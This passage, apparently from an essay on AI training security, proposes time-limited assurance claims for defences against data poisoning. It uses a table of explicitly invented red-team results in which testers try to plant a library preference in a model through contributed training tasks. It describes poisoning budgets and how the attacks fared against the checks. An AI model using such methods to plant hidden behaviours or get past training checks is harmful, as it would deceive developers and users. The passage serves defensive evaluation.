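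The stronger attackers in this study already existed when the researchers made the repairs, so the results don't show how well the repairs would hold up against the next generation of models. Nobody appears to have run even this limited test for poisons, which would involve building a defense stack against poisons that a weaker model designed and then attacking it with a stronger existing model.

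Developers should give each security claim an end date. Herley's argument supports this, because a prediction about security becomes testable once it covers a fixed period.

### A claim the developer can defend

Engineers who have to justify a system's safety often write an assurance case. *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* describes an assurance case as a claim that someone can evaluate, objective evidence, and an argument that connects the two and can include conditions and assumptions. The wording below follows this pattern. Its results are invented but match the earlier example in which attackers who knew only the design of the checks reached a preference of 64 percent.

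| Form of words | Running example |
|---|---|
| On [date], testers attacked [this version of the stack] in [this training setup]. | In September 2026, testers attacked version 4 of the stack, using small models and the developer's current training software. They repeated the strongest attack in one full-size run. |
| They tried to instil [payload], and counted [result] as a success. | They tried to instil a preference for library A, and counted a preference above 65 percent without an alarm as a success. |
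| They knew [parts of the stack] and could spend [budgets]. | They knew the design of all four checks but not the code, thresholds or held-out tasks. For each poison they could write 200 of 10,000 tasks, make 20 trial runs and use two weeks of expert work. |
| Their attacks were capable of succeeding, because [evidence]. | All 30 poisons pushed the preference above 65 percent when only the contributor's tests were running. The same testers also found eight of ten holes that colleagues had planted in a copy of the stack. |
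| Against the whole stack, [number] of [number] separate designs succeeded, and the strongest that passed reached [level]. | Against the whole stack, none of 30 separate designs succeeded. The strongest that passed reached 64 percent, compared with 50 percent for clean twins. |
| With 95 percent confidence, fewer than [bound] of poisons designed this way would succeed. A better design might do more. | With 95 percent confidence, fewer than 9.5 percent of poisons designed this way would succeed. A better design might do more. |
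| The claim does not cover [attackers, payloads and behavior]. | The claim does not cover attackers who have the code, who reached 70 percent in a separate test. Nor does it cover other payloads or tasks added during training. |
| It lapses on [date] or after [changes], and a single success within these limits refutes it. | It lapses on March 31, 2027, or earlier if the developer changes the model, the training method or a check, or if details of the stack leak. A single success within these limits refutes it. |

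On this evidence, the developer could reasonably accept 200 tasks from an outside contributor if the worst possible harm were a model that prefers a particular date library. The evidence would not justify giving a vendor copies of the checks, or relying on the stack to stop a payload that makes the model write insecure code.
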